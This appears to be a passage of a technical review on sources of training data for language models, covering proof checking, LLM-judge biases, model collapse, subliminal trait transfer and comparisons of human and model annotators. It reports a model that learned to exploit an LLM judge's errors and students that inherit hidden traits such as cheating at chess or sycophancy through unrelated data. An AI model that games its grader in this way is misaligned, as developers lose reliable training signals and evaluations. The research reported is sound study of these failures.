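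A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. But the problem first has to be translated into formal language, and Lean doesn't check whether the translation matches the original question. In one system that translated answers automatically before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were right.

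Wrong answers also become harder to catch as the model that writes them improves. One checker that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Training data filtered this way would have too few hard examples, and a larger share of those would be wrong.

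### Using the same check in reinforcement learning

Some errors do less harm in reinforcement learning than in a filtered dataset, because the model learns from differences in reward. With the weaker check in the example, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.40. Training still favours right answers, though the gap is 0.55 instead of the better check's 0.90. In supervised fine-tuning, the student would copy every wrong answer that passed the check.

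This holds only if the errors are random. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. The result may not carry over to other models. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. A mathematical version of Qwen2.5 could complete more than half of the problems in the same test when given the first part of each, so those problems were probably in its pretraining data.

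If a grader reliably accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model being trained can learn to write that kind. In another study, a model was trained on mathematics problems with a language model as judge. In five of ten runs, it ended up producing worthless answers that the judge accepted. The judge's error rate before training did little to predict this, because it was measured on answers written before the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

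Developers without an answer key sometimes treat the model's own most common answer as correct. This can work for a while, since the most common answer is often right. But in one long training run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Accepting the most common answer only if the proof checker Lean could verify it worked almost as well as using a true answer key. One model averaged 35.40 on nine tests with this method and 35.56 with the answer key.

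### When another model has to judge

Developers usually use a language model to judge open-ended writing because no program can check it, but the model's judgments can depend on things that shouldn't matter.

The order of the answers can bias a model's verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers in each pair and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question unchanged. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but 37 and 21 in 100 for two models from 2024. *BayesJudge* (2026) still found the bias in Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave inconsistent verdicts in 908 comparisons of summaries when the order changed, and in 794 of them chose whichever summary came second. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges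 and found the smallest effect in reasoning models and the most capable ones, and the largest in small, cheap ones.

Developers can ask a model to judge each pair of answers in both orders and drop the pairs where the winner changes. With a poor judge, this discards much of the data. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that the older open models it tested reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order was swapped.

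The effect of length now varies from judge to judge. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five 2026 models tended to turn against the better answer when it was padded. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured padded answers and Claude slightly disfavoured them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar split among reward models: an older one rewarded wordiness and some newer ones penalised it too much. A fixed deduction for length would therefore make some judges worse. Lukassen and colleagues also found that judges react as strongly as they did in 2024 to an emotional tone or an invented citation, though they may be right to distrust an invented citation.

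Researchers have long suspected that models prefer their own answers when grading. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge model's own answer was wrong or inferior, and replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. The judges often voted for the replacement too. On average, their uncertainty on hard questions explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

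Two other experiments help explain the remaining bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models rate selections of story ideas from a fixed list, so that no model could recognise its own prose. After excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, they found no overall preference for a model's own selections. But selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than selections labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Awuni and colleagues let judges see the models' prose and found that judges gave their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Adjusting for how predictable the judge found each text reduced this effect by 61%.

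Judges seem to favour familiar wording, and developers can reduce this bias by hiding who wrote each answer and using a judge from another model family. In the Olmo team's recipe, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers in many of the preference pairs and later scored Olmo's chat answers, so some of those scores may be higher because Olmo sounded like Qwen.

A judge without these biases could still measure the wrong thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers mostly validate model judges by comparing them with human ratings, which are often inconsistent. Judges also tend to interpret criteria in their own way. Even studies that used the same set of rated summaries gave their judges different definitions of "fluency", or none.

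A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but either can still be wrong. In one medical study in Gupta and Joshi's review, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge. A strong judge showed no such trend, yet judges who didn't see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric had left out much of what made an answer good, so applying it well wasn't enough.

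### Answers that suit the student

Two answers can pass the same check but differ in how useful they are for training. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected answers to about 80,000 reasoning and coding prompts from several models and removed those with wrong final answers. They then calculated the probability that the student model assigned to each remaining answer before fine-tuning, and trained the student on the most probable ones. The table gives average scores on coding and mathematics tests.

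| Student | Answers from the strongest teacher | Three times as many random answers | Answers most probable to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Although Llama 3.1 405B was the most capable teacher model, a teacher's fit with the student mattered more than its general ability for every student model. Training on an unfamiliar style may change many of the student's learned patterns at once, including useful ones from pretraining.

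A second experiment used existing answers from the open Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 datasets. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 when trained on the most probable answer to each of 350,400 prompts, compared with 32.8 when the answers were chosen at random and 33.2 when it was trained on all 1.58 million available examples. The comparison with random choice is the fairest because the prompts are the same and only the answers differ. Part of the gain may come from length, because each added word lowers the probability of the whole answer, so the method favours short answers.

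The best training answers seem to be close to what the student model would write, but not its own output. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, they scored lower than models trained on the original dataset (29.4 versus 36.8 for Llama 3.1 8B). Zhang and colleagues blame a loss of variety, which the next section covers.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test human-written answers separately, so applying their findings to those answers is an inference. A base model is trained on an enormous amount of human prose, so a well-explained human answer may fit it well. A specialist's terse notes, which skip steps that colleagues would fill in, are more likely to fit poorly. Developers who pay experts to write training answers could therefore get less from them than the experts' knowledge would suggest, even if every answer is correct.

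Choosing only the most probable answers would also be a mistake when the student needs to learn something unfamiliar, such as a new drug interaction. Instead, the student could draft several answers and the expert could correct the best one, keeping most of the student's wording and adding the missing fact.

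## What a model inherits from the model that wrote its data

The checks in the previous section cover one answer at a time. A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that don't show in any single answer, such as a narrower range of topics or a preference that the text never mentions.

### Manner without ability

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the copies nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers, most of which people had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

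Tests with known answers gave different results. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions and answers by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for LLaMA before fine-tuning. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98% after fine-tuning.

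This is expected if the teacher model has learned more facts than the student. ChatGPT's answer to a question about a battle may depend on facts that LLaMA never learned. Training still rewards LLaMA for stating them, but it can reuse the confident tone in every answer, while the facts help with few other questions. Gudibande and colleagues warn that such training can teach a model to guess. The training can also pass on good habits, since the copies produced less toxic text.

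The last row of the table shows that imitation can work when the data closely match the task. But some of the differences may come from format, because Natural Questions is scored only on exact matches, which favours a model trained on answers of a few words over one trained on chat.

Newer teacher models write out their reasoning, which gives the student model more to learn from because the steps for solving one equation apply to many others, unlike a single fact such as a date. Olmo 3's worked solutions in mathematics and code are closer to the narrow imitation that worked in 2023, on a far larger scale. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to whether a student can learn mathematics or programming from a teacher. It is a better guide to factual knowledge, because a student can learn to reason at length about drug interactions without knowing which drugs interact. Even a strong teacher's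 answers can stop helping, and further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers made Olmo worse.

### How rare content disappears

Suppose a very simple model learns a bell curve. It estimates the mean and variance from n values, then generates n new values from which the next model learns, and so on. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. That mean is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is, so the estimate comes out slightly low on average:

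E[ next variance ] = (1 − 1/n) × current variance.

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, reaching 37% of its original value after 100 generations. If the variance follows this path and the mean doesn't change, the share of values more than three original standard deviations from the mean falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. Multiplying each variance estimate by n/(n − 1) keeps the expected variance constant, but only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. In a typical run, the variance still shrinks towards zero.

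Words and facts can vanish. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts, a sample of 1,000 texts will miss it 37% of the time. If the sample misses it, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in that sample will never mention the fact, and no later model trained on its output can recover it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this kind of decline "model collapse". They found it in mixtures of bell curves, an image model and the language model OPT, according to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026). Limited samples are one cause, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds two others: the model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may not find the best version of the model. Errors from all three build up over the generations. Collapse removes rare cases instead of thinning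 the whole distribution evenly, according to earlier theory cited in *SynthSentry* (2026), so average scores can hide the damage.

### Whether keeping the old data prevents collapse

In the bell-curve example, each model sees only its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that it is more realistic to assume that old data stay in use. They studied linear regression, in which a model estimates d coefficients from T noisy data points and then generates T new points for its successor. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected error after n generations is

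- with only the newest data: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- with all data kept: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When developers keep all the earlier data, generation i supplies only 1/i of the training data, and because the error is squared, its noise adds only 1/i² to the sum. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column is approximate and covers a developer who discards old data but generates more each time.

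| Generation | Newest data only | Newest data only, in growing amounts | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The generated data do some harm even in the last column, since training on the original points alone would have kept the error at 1. If the generated points had been real data, the error after ten generations would have fallen to roughly a tenth. Developers use generated data because a teacher model may be more capable than the student and because checks remove bad answers, and this simple model leaves out both reasons.

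Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pretrained small language models on children's stories. Loss on test stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the researchers kept both. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the first dataset helps even when models wrote it. With images of faces, keeping the old data only slowed the decline. The models still generated both male and female faces but apparently stopped generating details such as glasses.

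Loss also rose faster when the models sampled their text at a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely words, than at 1.0. If one word has a probability of 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 0.3 cuts the second word's probability to about 0.07%.

Later theoretical papers support the contrast but differ on how much real data is enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves for linear regression that error grows without limit in almost every run when new data replace old, and that keeping all data almost surely prevents this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse can persist in a mixture of real and generated data, and suggests that developers may need fresh real data in every round. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser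 and colleagues, who found at least three other uses of the term, count only unlimited growth in error, so a model that permanently stops generating glasses hasn't collapsed by their definition.

Pretraining is closer to the case in which developers keep old data, because they still have the older web text and people continue to write. Post-training looks more like replacement, because models wrote nearly all the answers in the public datasets that Ma and colleagues counted. But the student model has already learned from human text in pretraining, and developers usually filter the new answers. A gradual loss of variety in what models write about, and how they write, is therefore a more realistic worry than models producing nonsense.

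Some evidence suggests that even one round of training on model-written data can reduce variety. Zhang, Dai and Peng found that models did worse after training on answers from a fine-tuned copy of themselves. They attributed this to a loss of variety, but the copy's answers may also have contained more mistakes.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a teacher can pass on a preference through data that have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the main experiment:

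1. The researchers tell a model in its system prompt that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues short sequences of numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators or breaks the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences, without the owl prompt.
5. They ask this student what its favourite animal is.

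The student names owls more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and written reasoning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud's team also had other models inspect the numbers, but these couldn't identify the trait. The preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which had a different starting point.

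Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why the starting point matters, at least for one small training step. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher's trait comes from a small change δ to them. On any input, this shifts the teacher's output by about Jδ, where J is a table of how much each weight affects each output. A student that learns to match the teacher's output by reducing the squared difference changes its own weights by εJᵀJδ, where ε is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

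δ · εJᵀJδ = ε‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. If the student and teacher start with different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer Jδ and the argument fails. The result also doesn't establish how large the effect will be after thousands of steps.

Blank and colleagues explain the effect in language models through steering vectors, which are fixed sets of values added to a model's internal activations. The owl prompt acts much like one of these vectors. It makes the model write about owls, but it also has side effects on unrelated text that are peculiar to that model. The filter removes mentions of owls but leaves the side effects. A student with the same internals can predict the teacher's numbers better by learning the whole vector, including the part about owls. When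 Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher and kept the prompt, almost nothing passed to the student. Preferences that a vector couldn't produce, such as those for giraffes and frogs, didn't transfer either.

When a student model picks up a trait as a side effect of training on its teacher's data, the transfer seems to be accidental. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer.

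Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much outside experiments. It depends on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. As the addition gets larger, the effect grows and then shrinks, and it disappears with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three open models. The effect also depends on the prompt. Students fine-tuned under a system prompt that named ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers about their favourite animal. Under Qwen's usual prompt, the same students did so in 0.9%, below the original model's 8.9%. These results may not hold for commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues' most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish its method.

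*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed in October that more complicated traits can also pass from a teacher to a student with the same starting model.

| Trait of the teacher | Unrelated data | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to general instructions | 44.1% correct | 26.6% after training on an ordinary model's answers |
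| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | About 90,000 number sequences | 23.5% in French | 0.0% with male names |
| Cheats in a chess game it can't otherwise win | 100,000 number sequences | Cheats in 58.3% of games | At most 7.3% after training on other models' numbers |

The letter-counting student learned from ordinary text, while the students in the other two rows also saw the probabilities that the teacher gave to alternative tokens. Without those probabilities, passing on the French rule took 4.5 million number sequences, and the student followed it at most 17.0% of the time. Restricting LoRA to part of the network raised the letter-counting student's accuracy to 59.8%. All of these students used LoRA, so the experiments don't address the objection about full fine-tuning. The letter-counting skill didn't pass from Qwen to Nemotron, a model from another family, although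 Nemotron could learn to count letters when trained on the task directly.

A model can pass on a trait by scoring another model's writing, even if it writes none of the data itself. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write numbers or invented words, which a judge model with a favourite animal then scored. In 17 of 46 usable set-ups, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the odds between two animals' names by about 7% and hardly affecting which animal the student chose. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another model family.

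Switching model families doesn't protect against every hidden trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested a method that hides a trait in training data by selecting pairs from an existing preference dataset. The method measures how much a system prompt describing the trait strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer in each pair, and keeps the pairs with the largest increases. Training on these pairs made several different student models more sycophantic or more inclined to harmful behaviour. The pairs probably share something in their content that any model can learn, even if a reader wouldn't notice it in a single pair.

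### When the writer and the checker share a blind spot

A developer who uses one model family to write, filter and grade data is in effect using it to check its own work. If a model has wrongly learned that a tax rule applies to everyone, it will write answers with that error, approve them as a judge, and perhaps include the error in the rubric.

Extra checks catch few such mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that the checks pass every right answer. In the first column below, each check independently misses 20% of the wrong answers. In the second, half of the wrong answers come from a misconception that the checks share. The checks always pass those answers and catch 80% of the rest.

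| | Independent mistakes | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left after one check | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong answers left after two checks | 4 | 52 |
| Answers that the second check rejects | 16 | 8 |

The second check rejects fewer answers in the worse dataset, so a developer watching the rejections would think that dataset was the cleaner one.

Developers can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap by testing both on questions with trusted answers. If each model is wrong on 10% of the questions and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 6%, the second model is wrong on 60% of the questions the first got wrong, and it will be a poor judge of the first model's answers to them.

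The work on crowdworkers who copy from chatbots showed that separate runs of the same model are correlated, so asking it twice doesn't give two independent opinions. A judge from another model family may not be enough either. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, judges that had got a question wrong often voted for another model's poor answer, so a second model helps only if it can answer the question correctly.

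People and models can also miss the same errors. In Gudibande and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's ratings of the ChatGPT copies followed the same trends as the crowdworkers'. GPT-4 favored ChatGPT slightly more than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because it detected more of the copies' errors or because the same company developed both models. A developer who took the agreement between the two sets of ratings as confirmation of the copies' quality would have overrated them.

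### Which safeguards help

External checks here are tests against something other than a model's opinion, such as reference answers or the result of running code.

| Problem | Fresh human data | Teacher or judge from another family | External checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner without ability | Little help if the student lacks the knowledge | Changes the manner, not the ability | Expose the gap |
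| Lost rare content | Most direct remedy | Helps if the two models have lost different things | Little help, and strict checks can remove more |
| Hidden traits | Not tested in these experiments | Stops most known cases, but not selected preference data | Reading the data fails; testing the student can work |
| Shared blind spots | Helps if the people know the subject | Helps if the second model knows more | Most direct remedy |

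Even a small amount of human data can help. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) improved models by adding 125 human-written examples to training data that was otherwise machine-generated. Added examples can restore rare content only if they cover what the model leaves out and people wrote them. Developers can't assume people wrote them now that crowdworkers use chatbots.

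A student model may learn less from a teacher in another family. Zhang, Dai and Peng found that students learn best from answers to which they already assign high probability, and a close relative is likely to write such answers. A close relative is also the most likely to pass on hidden traits. Olmo's developers mostly used Qwen models as teachers, which should avoid the kind of transfer seen with the owls. In Blank and colleagues' tests, steering an Olmo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting number sequences from a Qwen model with the same trait. Visible habits still pass between families, so Olmo's developers used filters to detect mentions of other developers.

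If developers suspect a hidden trait in training data, they can disrupt the signal that carries it before training. Shuffling the numbers in each sequence destroys the signal, and paraphrasing can too, as long as the paraphrasing model doesn't have the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts instead search for a system prompt that makes the training data more probable. The search found prompts that revealed the trait when the data had been selected for sycophancy or harmful behaviour, but nearly always returned generic ones when the data was chosen at random.

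Inherited traits are hard to detect in the trained student because they may appear in a different form or only under certain conditions. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Testing Dubiński and colleagues' French-speaking students only with men's names would have revealed no problem.

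## The sources compared on the same task, and combined

A developer can't choose between crowdworkers, experts and models by comparing separate studies of each, because the studies also use different tasks. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) gave four kinds of annotator the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, then trained the same models on each set of labels.

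### One thousand sentences, labelled four ways

In the easy subtask, annotators decided which of five aspects a sentence evaluated (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the hard subtask, they also marked the exact words that named the thing evaluated. For example, a sentence that praises the food and the wine gets one label in the easy subtask, "food, positive", but two in the hard one, one attached to "food" and the other to "wine".

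For each subtask, 15 German-speaking crowdworkers from Prolific labelled 200 sentences each. Three of them labelled every sentence, and a label stayed in the dataset if at least two chose it. Fifteen students from computer science and related subjects followed the same procedure. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, labelled every sentence five times with 30 worked examples in its prompt, and the researchers kept the labels that appeared in most runs. The expert was a doctoral student. Two experienced annotators separately labelled 924 other sentences to test the trained models.

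The table gives F1 scores out of 100. For agreement, F1 measures the overlap between the labels from two annotators or from two runs of Gemma. The trained model is Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Crowdworkers | Students | Gemma | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: agreement | 79.0 | 63.4 | 97.2 | One annotator |
| Easy: trained Llama | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Hard: agreement | 32.4 | 50.5 | 90.2 | One annotator |
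| Hard: labels in the final set | 1,040 | 1,092 | 1,405 | 1,426 |
| Hard: trained Llama | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

On the easy subtask, the source of the labels hardly mattered, even though two students misread the guidelines and marked aspects as neutral when a sentence didn't mention them. Over 200 sentences, this mistake produces several hundred false labels per student, which made agreement among the students low. Because so few students made the mistake, the vote removed nearly all of the false labels, and the final student set has 61 neutral labels, against 56 in the expert's.

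On the hard subtask, voting probably did some harm. Two annotators' labels matched only if they marked exactly the same words, and crowdworkers often marked too many words or split a phrase in two. If each of three annotators marks a phrase correctly 65% of the time and their wrong versions never match, at least two will be right 72% of the time, and the vote will delete the label the other 28%. The crowd's final set is close to this estimate, at 73% of the size of the expert's. A model trained on it learns to leave opinions unmarked, so the crowd's low score partly reflects the voting rule. A vote that accepted overlapping phrases might have produced better data from the same workers.

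Gemma mostly repeats its mistakes when it is run again. The labels from its five runs agreed with each other far more than those of the two experienced annotators who labelled the test sentences (72.2 F1), but Llama learned less from Gemma's labels than from the students' labels, which agreed only about half the time.

Whether the students' or Gemma's labels work better depends on the model being trained. MvP, an older method built on the small model T5, scored 60.7 with Gemma's labels and 56.8 with the students'. The expert's labels gave the best result for all three fine-tuned models on the hard subtask. Gemma itself, with 50 labelled examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, did slightly better with its own labels (65.6) than with the expert's (63.4), perhaps because its own labelling patterns were easy for it to follow. Donhauser and colleagues report only one statistically significant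 overall difference on this subtask, between the crowdworkers' and the students' labels.

The expert's score of 71.5 is weaker evidence for the value of expertise than it seems, because about 93% of the expert's labels came unchanged from earlier annotators. The expert, a doctoral student, had helped to curate an existing dataset and started from its labels, accepting 1,333, revising 92 and removing 10. The score therefore shows the value of a careful dataset with a further review. The expert also worked from guidelines that the test annotators had refined on small points, such as whether a job title counts as the thing evaluated. Knowing such conventions raises the score on this test without making the labels more useful elsewhere.

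### What a label costs

The crowdworkers' labels cost £0.41 (about $0.55) per sentence, including three annotators and the platform's fees, and each subtask took two days. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that running a model on the developer's own hardware costs at most $0.0025 per sentence, assuming 10,000 tokens per sentence. They estimate about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. The students worked for course credits and took several weeks. The expert needed several hours because the labels already existed.

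For 1,000 sentences, that comes to £410 for the crowd, $2.50 for the self-hosted model and $360 for the commercial one. Llama scored 0.8 points higher with the crowd's labels than with Gemma's on the easy subtask, and 0.8 points lower on the hard one. At these prices and with this voting rule, a developer would have had little reason to hire the crowd. But the machine price doesn't include the work of the people who wrote the guidelines, the 30 worked examples and the test labels, without which nobody would know how good Gemma's labels were.

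### When models match experts

In 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT labelled text better than crowdworkers did. Tseng, Chen and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) that early comparisons like this mostly used general tasks. They took 200 items from each of five datasets that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had labelled, and had models label them using the experts' guidelines. With plain prompts, four models from 2024 and early 2025 matched between 43% and 86.5% of the expert labels.

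The models' highest and lowest scores were both on legal text. They matched 83.5% to 86.5% of the labels for contract clauses, but only 43% to 47% of the labels for the function of passages in court decisions. Some of this gap may come from the number of labels to choose from. Still, a developer who concluded from the contract results that a model could label legal text in general would have been wrong about court decisions.

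Using more computation improved the models' labels little. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average accuracy of all four, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Taking the majority of five answers raised accuracy by 0.2 and 0.7 points for the two models tested. When three different models discussed their labels, accuracy improved and agreement became almost perfect, but discussion can rarely correct an item that all three mislabeled at the start. One of the three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seldom changed its label even when another model had the right one.

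Models also have trouble where people can't agree on what the categories mean. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks after a semester of training. They decided whether a sentence evaluated anything and, if so, whether it expressed feelings, judged people's behaviour or assessed things. A senior linguist and three open models also labelled 440 of the sentences. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, and the last row shows the best model for each column.

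| | Evaluates anything | Feelings | Behaviour | Things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Best model and senior linguist | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The comparison favours the models, which seem to beat the trained students on the finer categories. The second row measures agreement among three people at once, so disagreement between the two students lowers the score. Imamovic and colleagues also chose the models' prompt by how well its labels matched the senior linguist's on other sentences. They consider all the agreement scores too low for training a classifier. They partly blame their own guidelines, which didn't say whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies, a gap that better annotators can't fix.

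The broadest comparison is in translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study from Apple, compared four models with human annotators who marked errors in translations and scored them. One of its datasets covers 44 combinations of language pair and text type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 of these combinations, and significantly worse in 20.

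Such wins can mean little when human agreement is low. In another dataset, which covers 70 language pairs, most models agreed with people better than people agreed with each other on translations that didn't involve English, but human agreement on those translations was unusually low. For Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human annotation hardly agreed at all, and Gemini matched one round much better than the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using models in this way to find faulty human labels. But the round that matches the model isn't necessarily the better one, since annotators who copied from a chatbot could also match it.

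Models did worst where the instructions conflicted with what usually makes a translation good. About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators followed the instruction to score these translations zero, and their agreement was high, with an alpha above 0.90. The models had the same instructions but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate. Models also had trouble marking minor errors. On an older test set, human annotators' marks for minor errors overlapped with an F1 of 0.33, while no model scored above 0.17 against the human marks. For major errors, the F1 was 0.45 between humans and 0.43 for the best model. Minor errors matter more as translation systems improve, because they become the main difference between good systems.

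*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 online comments, half of them hateful, in Bangla, a widely spoken language with little labelled data. None met the paper's standard for a human-like annotator, which includes an F1 and a kappa of at least 85%. Larger models weren't reliably better. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to label as a journalist, or as someone who wasn't one, changed 31% of its labels. The models' explanations closely resembled human ones even when the labels were wrong, although the similarity measures gave nearly every explanation a high score. All the models are fairly old, and the labels overlap. Removing the "offensive" label improved accuracy more than removing any other.

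Together, these studies suggest that a model is most likely to match experts when the text itself contains the answer and the guidelines settle borderline cases. Coarse labels and a language variety with plenty of text online also help. A model's size, its consistency across repeated runs and the fluency of its explanations are poor predictors of whether it will match experts. These findings come from a few studies that used different models and measures, so developers still have to test a model on their own task.

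### People write the prompts, a model writes the answers

Developers can also divide the work between people and models, most simply by using people's prompts and a model's answers. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues described earlier, users' prompts led to a score of 6.20 on MT-Bench and machine-written prompts to 5.61, though selection may explain part of the gap. A second comparison is fairer in this respect because both sets of prompts had gone through a quality filter. Each set had 200,000 examples, and Gemma 2 27B wrote all the answers. Users' prompts again led to the higher score, 6.50 compared with 5.82.

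In the main experiment, only one of the four student models, OLMo 2 13B, scored higher with machine-written prompts than with users' prompts (6.85 against 6.49). The machine-written set had answers from a different model and contained conversations of several turns, while the users' set had only opening messages. Each MT-Bench item has a question and a follow-up. With users' prompts, OLMo scored higher on the first question (7.50 against 7.16) but much lower on the follow-up (5.39 against 6.50). The exception therefore seems to come from the lack of follow-up messages in the users' set, which a developer could add.

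Ma and colleagues also machine-translated the users' prompts into Japanese and had models answer them in Japanese. The translated prompts still asked about the same things, and while all five student models became better at following Japanese instructions, they remained weak on questions about Japanese culture.

### A small share of human examples

Another option is to have a model write most of the examples and people write a few. Ashok and May tested this on eight datasets for checking claims or answering questions about a given text. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new examples from the same texts, and the researchers replaced a growing share of the human examples with these while keeping the total constant. Replacing up to 90% usually reduced accuracy only a little, but replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. The 125 human examples mentioned earlier, which reliably helped, made up only 2.5%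 of a set of 5,000.

To compare the two kinds of example, Ashok and May fitted a curve to the results from purely machine-written sets of different sizes n:

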